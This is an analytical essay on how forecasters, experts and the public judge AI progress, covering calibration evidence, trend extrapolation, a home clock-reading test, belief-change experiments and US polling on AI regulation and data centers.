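A record of accurate forecasts is a good reason to trust one person over another. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are a small minority, about 1.5% of a self-selected group, whom researchers identified by their results. Any group chosen this way will include some lucky people, but superforecasters kept doing well on geopolitical questions for several years, so luck can't explain most of their success. The paper's other objection, that tournament questions are clear-cut, is harder to answer, because many of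 the things people want to know about AI are not.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, to see whether short-term accuracy could help identify whose long-term views to trust. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

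One likely reason is that the scores, based on only 38 questions, were a weak measure of skill. If only a fifth of the variation in scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on long-term risk would show up as about 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero with 169 participants.

The short-term questions may also test the wrong beliefs. Someone can forecast the price of hydrogen well and know nothing about whether people could control a very capable AI system. Two people who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about whether such a system could be controlled. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of such risks get slow feedback on their accuracy and lack good proxies for long-run outcomes.

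Among LEAP's public participants, accuracy on earlier questions was also only weakly correlated with views on AI (−0.2 to 0.27). More accurate participants tended to expect less progress in drug discovery and driverless cars, but more AI investment and more use of AI for companionship. So good forecasters weren't consistently more skeptical or more optimistic about AI.

A forecaster's track record is more useful when it covers the same kind of question as the one being asked. Machine-learning researchers' benchmark forecasts became better calibrated after a year of practice, which is a reason to listen to them about next year's benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending such methods to distant questions as an open problem.

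### Extending the trend

In the XPT, extrapolating the current trend was more accurate than the typical forecaster in both groups. Measuring public views against such a trend also seems to avoid having to decide whom to trust, though someone still has to choose the trend, its starting point and its endpoint.

Kokotajlo's simplest model shows how much depends on these choices. It tracks how many times faster AI makes programming at a leading AI company. He assumes that this speed-up, minus 1, doubles every five months, and that AI could replace the company's programmers when the speed-up reaches 20. The time remaining is:

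Months = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ (current speed-up − 1))

| Current speed-up | Source | Time until it reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | About 44 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | About 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic employees' own estimates | About 13 months |

The same trend gives an answer of about one year or nearly four, depending on the starting point, which nobody has measured well. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. The endpoint matters less here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's fuller model, adds less than four months. If the doubling time were twice as long, every figure in the last column would also double.

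People who accept the same measurements can still disagree about what they imply. Some think AI systems able to automate AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic, and a trend line in research ability can't resolve that disagreement. For this reason, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters.

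If recent trends are the benchmark, the experts can seem to be the ones who are wrong. White-collar employment in the US would grow by 6.8% between January 2025 and December 2030 if it followed its recent trend, but the median expert expected 2%. The experts may be right to expect a break in the trend, or they may be too pessimistic. LEAP didn't ask them how much of the slowdown they attributed to AI.

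### Waiting for the outcome

Calibration depends on outcomes, so outcomes are the only standard nobody can reasonably reject. But the XPT's next questions resolve in 2030, and LEAP's question about AGI could stay open until 2100.

Early results also tend to favor the enthusiasts. A forecast that AI will stay below some score until 2030 can be proved wrong at any time, but it can't be proved right until 2030. Suppose a skeptic and an enthusiast disagree about ten milestones, and AI will reach five of them by 2030, three of those by 2026. In 2026 the enthusiast will have been right three times and the skeptic not at all, but by 2030 each will have been right five times.

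LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are partly subject to this bias. The forecasts were wrong, but we already know that because progress was fast. The XPT and AI Digest forecasts are fairer evidence, since most of those questions had a fixed date when either side could have turned out to be right.

There may be no way to tell whether AGI has arrived without relying on opinion. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered. LEAP will consider AGI to have arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it has. For other questions that lack reliable data, the institute plans to ask the panelists for their best estimate when the forecast date arrives. The public's forecasts would then be scored against later expert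 opinion, which will be better informed than today's but could still be wrong.

### Lay views inside the experts' range

The fairest standard depends on the question. For a benchmark score next year, the trend is a reasonable guide until the actual score is known. For work hours in 2030 or AGI, the full range of expert forecasts is a better standard than the median.

By that standard, many lay views that look wrong are defensible. The public's median forecast for the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030 was 10%, compared with the experts' 18%. But a quarter of the experts said 9% or less, so a forecast of 10% is within the range of expert opinion. Similarly, the median expert gave a one-in-five chance that AGI will not arrive this century, so people who doubt that it will are not far outside expert opinion either.

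Expert disagreement doesn't justify every public view. For FrontierMath in 2030, the public's median forecast was 50%, while about three quarters of experts forecast 60% or more. A person's confidence also matters. Someone whose best guess is 10% of work hours but who thinks 25% is possible is close to many experts, whereas someone certain that the figure will stay below 9% disagrees with the typical expert, who gave a 75% chance that it would be at least 9%.

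It also matters whether we are judging one person or a whole population. If ordinary people differed from the median expert only as experts differ from one another, about half of them would expect more progress than the median expert and half would expect less. In LEAP, the US public sample tended to expect less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts. Each person's view may be defensible, but the public's overall tendency needs an explanation. The public could be missing something, or the experts could share a bias toward their own subject.

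### Beliefs that are wrong by any standard

We can sometimes tell that a set of beliefs is wrong without knowing what will happen. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AGI will exist by 2035 and a 20% chance that it will exist by 2045. Assuming AGI continues to exist once it is built, these forecasts contradict each other, because the chance for 2045 must be at least as high as the chance for 2035. The table compares this person's average Brier score with that of someone who gives 25% for both dates.

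| What happens | 30% and 20% | 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 0.565 | 0.5625 |
| AGI between 2036 and 2045 | 0.365 | 0.3125 |
| No AGI by 2045 | 0.065 | 0.0625 |

For any contradictory set of probabilities, there is a consistent set that scores better whatever happens. So we can call contradictory beliefs wrong even if experts disagree completely about AGI. But the test doesn't show which of two contradictory numbers to change, and a person who gives 1% for both dates passes it.

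It is harder to show that the public's forecasts contradict each other. LEAP's public sample expected AI's time horizon to grow quickly during 2026 and much more slowly over the next decade. But growth could slow sharply, and the two median forecasts may not match any one person's beliefs.

A belief can also be wrong because evidence doesn't move it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is on a rapid path. They also think AI has a 90% chance of passing a certain test this year if progress is rapid, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If AI passes, their 20% should rise to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. If it doesn't, their 20% should fall to about 3%. Someone who stays at 20% either way is contradicting their own earlier estimates, and we can see this without knowing the true probability.

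These two possible changes balance out because the person gives AI a 42% chance of passing, and the average of 43% and 3%, weighted by their probabilities, is again 20%. This is why *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* notes that people who update their beliefs properly shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. Anyone whose forecasts keep moving the same way year after year should have moved further at the start.

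Experts can fail this test too. Among the forecasters in that visualization, only Benjamin Todd moved his AGI date earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. This reversal is less suspicious than a steady drift. But people who change their minds together are probably reacting to the same news, so they provide fewer independent opinions than their number suggests.

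LEAP's public participants barely changed their view of AI's eventual impact over nine months of fast progress. The survey can't distinguish people who had good reason not to change their view from people whom no evidence would persuade, because it didn't record beforehand what would change their minds.

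## How can someone without expertise keep a calibrated view of AI?

People without expertise can state their views in a way that lets evidence correct them, even though they can't settle the experts' disputes. It helps to estimate each ability separately, give a range instead of a single date, and write down in advance what would change the estimate. For an American in October 2026, three such views might look like this.

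| Subject | Estimate | Sign that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| How often an AI system reads a wall clock correctly from a photo | About 60% of the time, probably between 25% and 90% | Ten right out of ten, or three or fewer |
| Share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 | Probably 8% to 25% | Less than 6% or more than 10% at the end of 2027 |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | Even odds by the late 2050s, and a one-in-five chance of none this century | Time horizons that stop growing for two years, or AI that reliably finishes month-long projects outside programming |

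The estimates are separate because an AI system's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another. The range for work hours comes from projecting the growth since 2024 forward in several ways. A figure below 6% or above 10% at the end of 2027 would fit none of those projections.

Single forecast dates go out of date quickly, so a range of several decades is more useful to remember. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date AI researchers gave for human-level machine intelligence was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in a survey from 2023. Someone who remembered a range would have needed only to shift it.

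### What an hour of training does

The best evidence that training can improve people's judgment comes from the forecasting tournaments that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which gave some of its forecasters less than an hour of training a year. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that some of these forecasters learned to reason with probabilities and others to think through scenarios. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) found that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of an untrained group over the four years.

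In the ten-milestone example, the overconfident sorter scored 0.20 and the well-calibrated sorter 0.16. An improvement of 6% to 11% would lower the first score to between 0.18 and 0.19, closing roughly a third to a half of the gap. This is a good result for an hour's work, especially since Collins notes little evidence that training people out of their biases usually helps.

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, the probability training encouraged people to ask how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates when they had them. Similar events are harder to find for AI, which has no long record. The nearest substitute is a recent trend, and the AI Digest participants, who started from current scores, did well with forecasts one year ahead.

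The results may not carry over fully to the general public. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The questions were also mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, so forecasters soon learned whether they had been right. Nobody gets such quick feedback on a forecast for 2050. People can still practice matching their confidence to their accuracy, for example with the public training game that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, developed for its own staff and mentions in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*.

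### Telling people what experts expect

Giving people facts or forecasts takes less effort than training them, but the effects are unpredictable. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, describes an experiment in which people in the US and Japan were shown one of two expert estimates of the share of current jobs that generative AI would replace, 14% or 47%. People in both countries revised their beliefs, but the researchers chose which estimate each person saw, so moving toward it didn't necessarily make them better calibrated.

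In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. Some read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes the results, which were mostly null. Earlier dates generally didn't increase worry about job loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but didn't change policy views. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), perhaps because it seemed more believable.

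People who dismissed the 2026 date showed good judgment, although Menon and Zhang call their beliefs "stubborn". By October 2026 there was still little sign of mass job loss. These people would have scored poorly in an experiment that counts every change of mind as learning.

Even when information changes beliefs, it may not change what people do. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar found in *Beliefs about Bots* that German tax advisers underestimated how much of their firms' work could be automated. Telling them so raised their estimates but left their short-run hiring plans unchanged. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who had learned how accurate an AI's recommendations were had somewhat better-calibrated beliefs about its accuracy, but they followed its advice about as much as people who hadn't.

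The effect of new information may also wear off. *Do People Have Economic Expectations?* (Andre, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) found that many households have no existing expectations about important economic variables and make them up when asked. These households respond more strongly to new information, but the change doesn't last as long. If many people have no settled view of AI, experiments that measure beliefs minutes after a briefing will overstate its lasting effect.

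Experts may be hard to persuade because they have already heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts short readings and found no significant change in their beliefs.

A video of AI succeeding at a task once shows only that it can do the task, and a worker also needs to know how often it fails. Still, a demonstration might seem more convincing than a forecast. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of their own jobs. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

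### Knowing more about AI, or only feeling that one does

In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues asked people in the US, Germany and Italy how language models work, offering three answers and a reward for choosing the right one. Only 24% chose the correct answer, that the models work by prediction, fewer than the 33% expected from random guessing.

Teaching people this doesn't necessarily help them use AI. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian high school students a short text about ChatGPT. One group's version also explained how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The students then decided whether to accept ChatGPT's answers to eight math puzzles. Half of the answers were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

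| Group | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Made the correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 48.7% | 36.8% | 57.2% |
| Short introduction only | 55.9% | 19.1% | 62.5% |

The small drop in accepting wrong answers could easily be chance, while the rise in rejecting right ones was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students warier in general without making them better at spotting errors, yet they felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. With only 36 students, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Even when students rejected a wrong answer, they went on to solve the puzzle only 22 out of 69 times.

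Longer teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved how students aged 13 to 15 judged AI answers in a science task, but the students' ratings of their own skills didn't predict how well they did. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also found, in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, that self-reported AI literacy doesn't match test results. Similarly, Americans who called their AI knowledge advanced in the Bryson Gillette survey resembled its lowest scorers.

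Some kinds of AI literacy even seem to come with more overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people using ChatGPT overestimated their own performance, and those who knew more about AI overestimated it more.

AI literacy training and payment for accuracy offer limited protection against wrong AI answers that sound right. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the program may still have helped. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which people could consult a model that was usually wrong.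 Paying them for accuracy raised their share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people without AI got right.

Warnings have had some success against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before talking to a model that tried to change their views. A warning like this makes people better calibrated only if it lowers their trust in bad arguments more than in good ones. The Estonian result is a reason to check whether it does.

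Using AI on real work can correct some mistaken beliefs about it. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), participants rated generative AI before and after using it to develop scientific ideas. Afterward they trusted its recommendations slightly more and found it slightly more useful for designing research, but their ratings of its speed and the effort it saved fell the most. Yu and colleagues found that people overestimate AI's speed and the effort it saves, though a couple of quick tasks didn't correct this in their participants.

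### Ten photos of a clock

Reading an analog clock is a good ability to test at home because anyone can check the answer, and there are published scores to compare with. When ClockBench, a benchmark of 180 custom analog clocks, came out in 2025, people scored 89.1% and the best AI model scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By May 2026, the best score on the leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* was 39.4%, though the leaderboard didn't yet include the newest models.

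Odds are the easiest way to turn this trend into a starting estimate. A score of 13.3% means odds of about 0.15 to 1, and 39.4% means 0.65 to 1, so the odds rose about fourfold. Another fourfold rise would bring the score to about 72%, and no rise would leave it at 39%. An ordinary wall clock is probably easier than ClockBench's custom designs, so 60% is a reasonable guess.

How firmly should you hold a guess like that? One way to decide is to treat it as if it came from a small number of earlier clocks. Five seems about right for such rough evidence, so the guess counts as three right and two wrong. After a test, the new estimate is:

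Estimate = (3 + right answers) ÷ (5 + clocks tested)

A few details matter in the test itself:

- Set the clock to random times, because a photo file often records when someone took it.
- Start a new conversation for each photo, and decide beforehand how close an answer must be, perhaps within a minute.
- Use several clocks if you can. synthsentience, in *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, reports that models read a hand well when its tip reaches the numbers and badly when it stops short, as hour hands usually do.
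- Write down the exact model and the date. On ClockBench's leaderboard, one version of GPT-5 scored 32.8% and another 11.1%.

| Right out of ten | New estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 87% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 0 | 20% |

Suppose the system reads all ten correctly. Someone who started with this 60% estimate should have given a perfect score only about a 7% chance, so raising the estimate to 87% is reasonable, though that is still well short of certainty.

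A system that misreads a quarter of all clocks has a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of reading ten in a row correctly. At a failure rate of 26%, the chance is 4.9%. By the usual 95% standard, ten successes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Allowing for the doubtful starting estimate raises that limit to about 30%. Ruling out failure rates above 5% would take 59 correct answers in a row.

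A possible failure rate of one in four matters more in some uses than in others. Nobody is harmed if a chatbot misreads a kitchen clock in a holiday photo, but ten correct readings would be a poor reason to let it read a pressure gauge unchecked. According to the same newsletter, similar errors should be expected on gauges and speedometers, where a needle also points at a scale. The clock test is therefore some evidence about how well the system reads dials in general, but almost none about whether it can prepare a tax return.

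### Why most people won't do this

Testing a chatbot on ten photos might take half an hour. Testing five abilities every three months would take ten hours a year, and the results would still go out of date. The best ClockBench score tripled between the benchmark's launch and May 2026, so a person who tested a chatbot in 2025 and never tried again would probably underrate today's chatbots. Many important abilities are also impossible to test at home, since few people can judge a mathematical proof or wait months to score a set of political forecasts.

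A layperson can save effort by copying the ranges of forecasters with a good record on the same kind of question. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) write in *Forecasting Tournaments* that tournaments show which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics. The layperson still has to find these forecasters and check again from time to time.

Many people could reasonably decide that keeping a calibrated view of AI isn't worth the trouble. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes gains little from a better estimate of when AGI will arrive. Andre and colleagues found that people without economic expectations rely more on rules of thumb that don't require them, and similar rules work for AI. For example, a person who checks any answer where a mistake would matter doesn't need an opinion about the model's accuracy. That rule is less help to someone choosing a degree or a career,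 who has to act on some view of what AI will be able to do years from now.

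## What happens to democratic preparation when the public misjudges AI?

A person who misjudges a chatbot can limit the damage by checking its answers, but the effects of voters misjudging AI are harder to undo because laws and training programs take years to change. In the US, where most of the evidence comes from, doubt about AI is widespread, but people still care about regulating it. Misjudgment probably has more effect on which rules people want and how urgently politicians treat the subject. This conclusion is tentative because pollsters seldom ask the same people both what AI can do and what the government should do about it.

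Beliefs about AI can affect a country's preparation in at least four ways, and errors in either direction can do harm.

| What beliefs affect | If people underestimate AI | If people overestimate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for laws | Laws deal with today's mistakes and nuisances and miss what stronger systems could do | Laws restrict useful technology to prevent dangers that never come |
| AI's rank among voters' concerns | Politicians gain nothing by acting early | AI crowds out more pressing problems |
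| Training and careers | People train for work that AI will soon do | People avoid work that will still need them |
| What politicians feel safe ignoring | Nobody plans for large job losses or dangerous systems | Officials give AI companies a free hand to win a race |

### Most Americans want AI slowed and controlled

AP-NORC Center (2026) interviewed 2,140 US adults in late September. 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation. Roughly three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast.

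A week earlier, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, and more thought the government should restrict AI development than promote it. But most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to do while slowing down unless China slows too or the US has a large enough lead.

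In June, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced than the US in developing AI, 12% said the US was, and 33% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The record scores on Epoch's index, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, suggest that the 36% are wrong about the most capable systems, though some may have been thinking of robots or factories. This mistake could lead people to accept looser rules to catch up, but there is little sign of that. Democrats, who were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% to 30%), were less likely to call US leadership extremely or very important (34% to 54%).

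The September polls fit the idea that people can doubt AI's abilities and still want rules for it, but they don't prove it. Neither published account separates respondents by what they think AI can do, so the people who want strict control may be the ones who expect powerful AI soon. CBS News found that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, which suggests they don't see the technology as weak. In the 2025 survey summarized by the Future of Life Institute, two-thirds thought advanced AI would probably cause significant harm to humanity if developers built it without proper safeguards.

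That survey comes closest to a test, because it also scored people's knowledge of what AI can do now. The highest scorers were the wariest of expert-level AI, but nearly half of the lowest scorers also wanted developers to make sure it was safe first or never build it. Knowing little about AI's abilities therefore doesn't make people indifferent to its risks. But the scores don't separate people who underrate AI from people who overrate it.

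Demand for a slowdown also came before most of the recent progress. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023, 71% of Americans surveyed supported government regulation that slows AI development. In the same survey, 49% said AI was developing too fast, compared with 64% in the 2026 poll. However, 19% of the 2023 respondents chose "not sure", while almost everyone in the 2026 poll picked one of the three answers about pace. Without the unsure respondents, the 2023 figure is about 60%.

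| Pace of AI development | 2023, everyone | 2023, without "not sure" | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 49% | 60% | 64% |
| Fine, or about right | 30% | 37% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2.5% | 3% | 8% |

On this rough comparison, the share who said "too fast" rose by only about four points during three years of rapid improvement, and even that rise may only reflect differences in the surveys' samples and wording. Either way, most people seem to have formed their view of AI's pace before they could have seen what the newest systems do.

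*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The institute advocates regulation, and an off switch is easy to support in the abstract. High support in polls like this one doesn't show how much people would give up for such measures.

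### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Politicians respond to what people vote on, so AI's rank among voting issues matters more to them than people's general opinion of it. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That put it 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy at 84%. The figure was 54% among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34% among supporters of Republican candidates.

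Other polls gave very different impressions of how much voters cared about AI data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which only 3% of voters considered them the country's most important issue. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its exit polls that they were a major factor for over half of voters in the November midterms.

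These figures can all be right, because voters can call many issues major when they rate each one separately but can name only one when they have to choose. In exit poll results from CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said this of government corruption. Just over half said it of data centers. When voters chose a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

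Local votes on data centers were more lopsided. Reason counts 41 local ballot measures, most proposing bans, pauses or tighter zoning, and opponents of data centers won all but two. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio and that some only require approval for new buildings.

It is less clear that the issue decided races between candidates. Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to gain. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to campaign on the issue.

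The votes are weak evidence of how capable people think AI is. Voters' main worry about data centers is electricity prices, according to Reason. This fits what an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group predicted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), that AI would be "background music" that amplified economic anxieties. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has a good reason to oppose a data center that might raise their power bill. Doubt about AI can therefore lead to more restrictions on data centers rather than on what the AI systems inside them do.

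### Changing beliefs and measuring policy support

Experiments, unlike polls, can show whether people would want different policies if their beliefs about AI changed. In the most direct one, by Menon and Zhang, reading that AI could replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060 didn't change Americans' policy views, according to UC Merced. Menon and Zhang didn't test whether people found the forecasts credible, so participants may have doubted the dates, or believed them and seen no reason to change their views.

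Battiston and colleagues ran a larger experiment in late 2024, with 3,979 people in the US, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy. The optimistic version promised new jobs and higher productivity, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows the changes from these figures in percentage points.

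| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The effects were small, and a real speech would probably have had even smaller ones, since participants couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement. The effects also didn't last. Among the 2,991 participants who answered a follow-up survey a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy views. Only about 3% of the full sample signed a petition.

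Menon and Zhang's experiment would fail to detect a 6.7-point shift in a yes-or-no answer roughly one time in three, assuming its 2,440 participants were split into four equal groups of about 610. The experiment makes a large effect of timelines on policy support unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that warnings about fast progress will build support for new laws. They are also mildly reassuring about the effects of exaggerated forecasts, because people who read that AI could replace workers in many professions by 2026, which now looks far too early, didn't demand drastic measures.

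### Training and careers

People who underestimate AI may spend years preparing for work that it will soon do. Employment of young Americans has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, which is a reason to take this risk seriously, though economists dispute how much of the fall AI caused.

Overestimation can mislead people just as badly. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Ten years later hospitals still depend on radiologists. A medical student who avoided radiology because of his prediction would have given up a good career, and a hospital that stopped training radiologists couldn't have replaced them quickly, since training one takes years.

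There is little direct evidence on how beliefs about AI affect such choices. German tax advisers in an experiment by Brüll and colleagues raised their estimates of automation but did not change their hiring plans. That may have been sensible, because the figures they saw were a research institute's estimates of what technology could do, and regulation or clients' preferences may keep firms from using it.

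An experiment registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) may provide better evidence, because its planned measures include whether people sign up to learn new skills, which is closer to a career choice than an answer to a question about careers. It ran in June 2026 and assigned participants to different videos and information.

### What politicians feel safe ignoring

Battiston and colleagues see their results as an explanation for politicians' silence on AI. Two of the three statements made people less willing to sign a petition, and people who read a statement were more likely to choose the balanced petition over the extreme ones. A party that campaigned on AI might therefore gain little. Nobody knows who will gain or lose from AI in the long term, which also makes it hard for parties to decide whose votes to seek.

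The explanation is only partly convincing. The pessimistic statement most resembled a campaign against AI, and it raised demand for intervention without reducing willingness to sign. Two years later, politicians did campaign on data centers, where voters could see what they stood to lose. No party yet clearly owns the issue of AI's effects on work and safety. In the September poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party could handle it better.

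If voters doubt that AI will become very powerful, politicians risk little by dismissing the possibility. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) quotes testimony to the US Congress by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. She said that people in policy discussions often treat talk of artificial general intelligence as a fantasy or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the large companies are seriously trying to build it. But according to the paper, policy leaders have often deferred to AI experts, including company leaders. If officials overestimate AI, they could therefore give too much influence to people with a financial stake in it.

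Public expectations control only some of what a government does. Officials can restrict AI systems without a public campaign, but large programs such as retraining or income support need votes and money. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In a LEAP survey that closed two days earlier, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030.

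Such programs are also hard to design before people know what they are for. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* criticizes AI companies for proposing ambitious redistribution plans while it remains unclear whether AI will cause mass job loss. It argues that lasting social contracts usually come from pressure by the people affected and can't be imposed on a public that hasn't decided what it wants. This is a fair objection to settling the details now, but a weaker one to building capacity, such as an unemployment system that could handle a sudden surge in claims.

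### Which mistake costs more?

Hinton, whose prediction about radiologists was premature, now warns against underestimating how fast AI will advance. In 2023 he said he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He argues that researchers need to learn how to control such systems before anyone builds them. By autumn 2026, leaders of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

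AI may improve faster than governments can respond. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 64-fold in the two years that a major law might take to pass. Even if they double only every seven months, they will grow about 11-fold. A legislature that waits until most voters are convinced could write rules for systems that are already out of date.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think exaggerated expectations are the greater danger. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's effects depend on its adoption, which many constraints keep slow. dkalish points out in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that they don't rule out far more capable AI, but reject scenarios in which it arrives within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that drastic measures against an imagined superintelligence, such as restricting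 who may build advanced AI, would concentrate power in a few companies and do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that exaggeration serves AI companies more directly, because presenting AGI as imminent helps justify fast investment and light regulation. But Amodei cites fast progress as a reason for restraint, and the highest scorers on the 2025 ability test were the most cautious about building expert-level AI. The effect of exaggeration seems to depend on who believes it and what else they fear. Among people who expect powerful AI soon, an official worried about China may want fewer rules, while a voter worried about losing control may want more.

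Past overreactions give the critics some support. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that in 2024 the World Economic Forum named AI-powered misinformation the world's greatest short-term threat. AI had little apparent effect on that year's US election, and Cato sees no sign that it disrupted the 2026 midterms. However, AI companies set up teams to watch for election interference in 2026, and it's hard to know whether a precaution worked or was unnecessary.

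Judging whether a safety rule is worth its cost requires an estimate of how likely the harm is. LEAP respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the US public sample. Nobody knows yet which is closest. Suppose the event would cause $100 billion in damage and a safety rule costing $10 billion would prevent part of it. The table shows the expected saving, which is the probability times the damage prevented.

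| Damage the rule would prevent | Expected saving at the public's 35% | Expected saving at the experts' 62% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $17.5 billion | $31 billion |
| $20 billion | $7 billion | $12.4 billion |
| $10 billion | $3.5 billion | $6.2 billion |

Under either forecast, the rule is worth its cost in the first row but not in the last. The difference between the public's and the experts' forecasts changes the decision only in the middle row. This comparison leaves out when the damage would occur and the chance of something much worse. Still, it suggests that misjudging AI does little harm when a precaution is very cheap or very ineffective, and the most harm when the decision is close.

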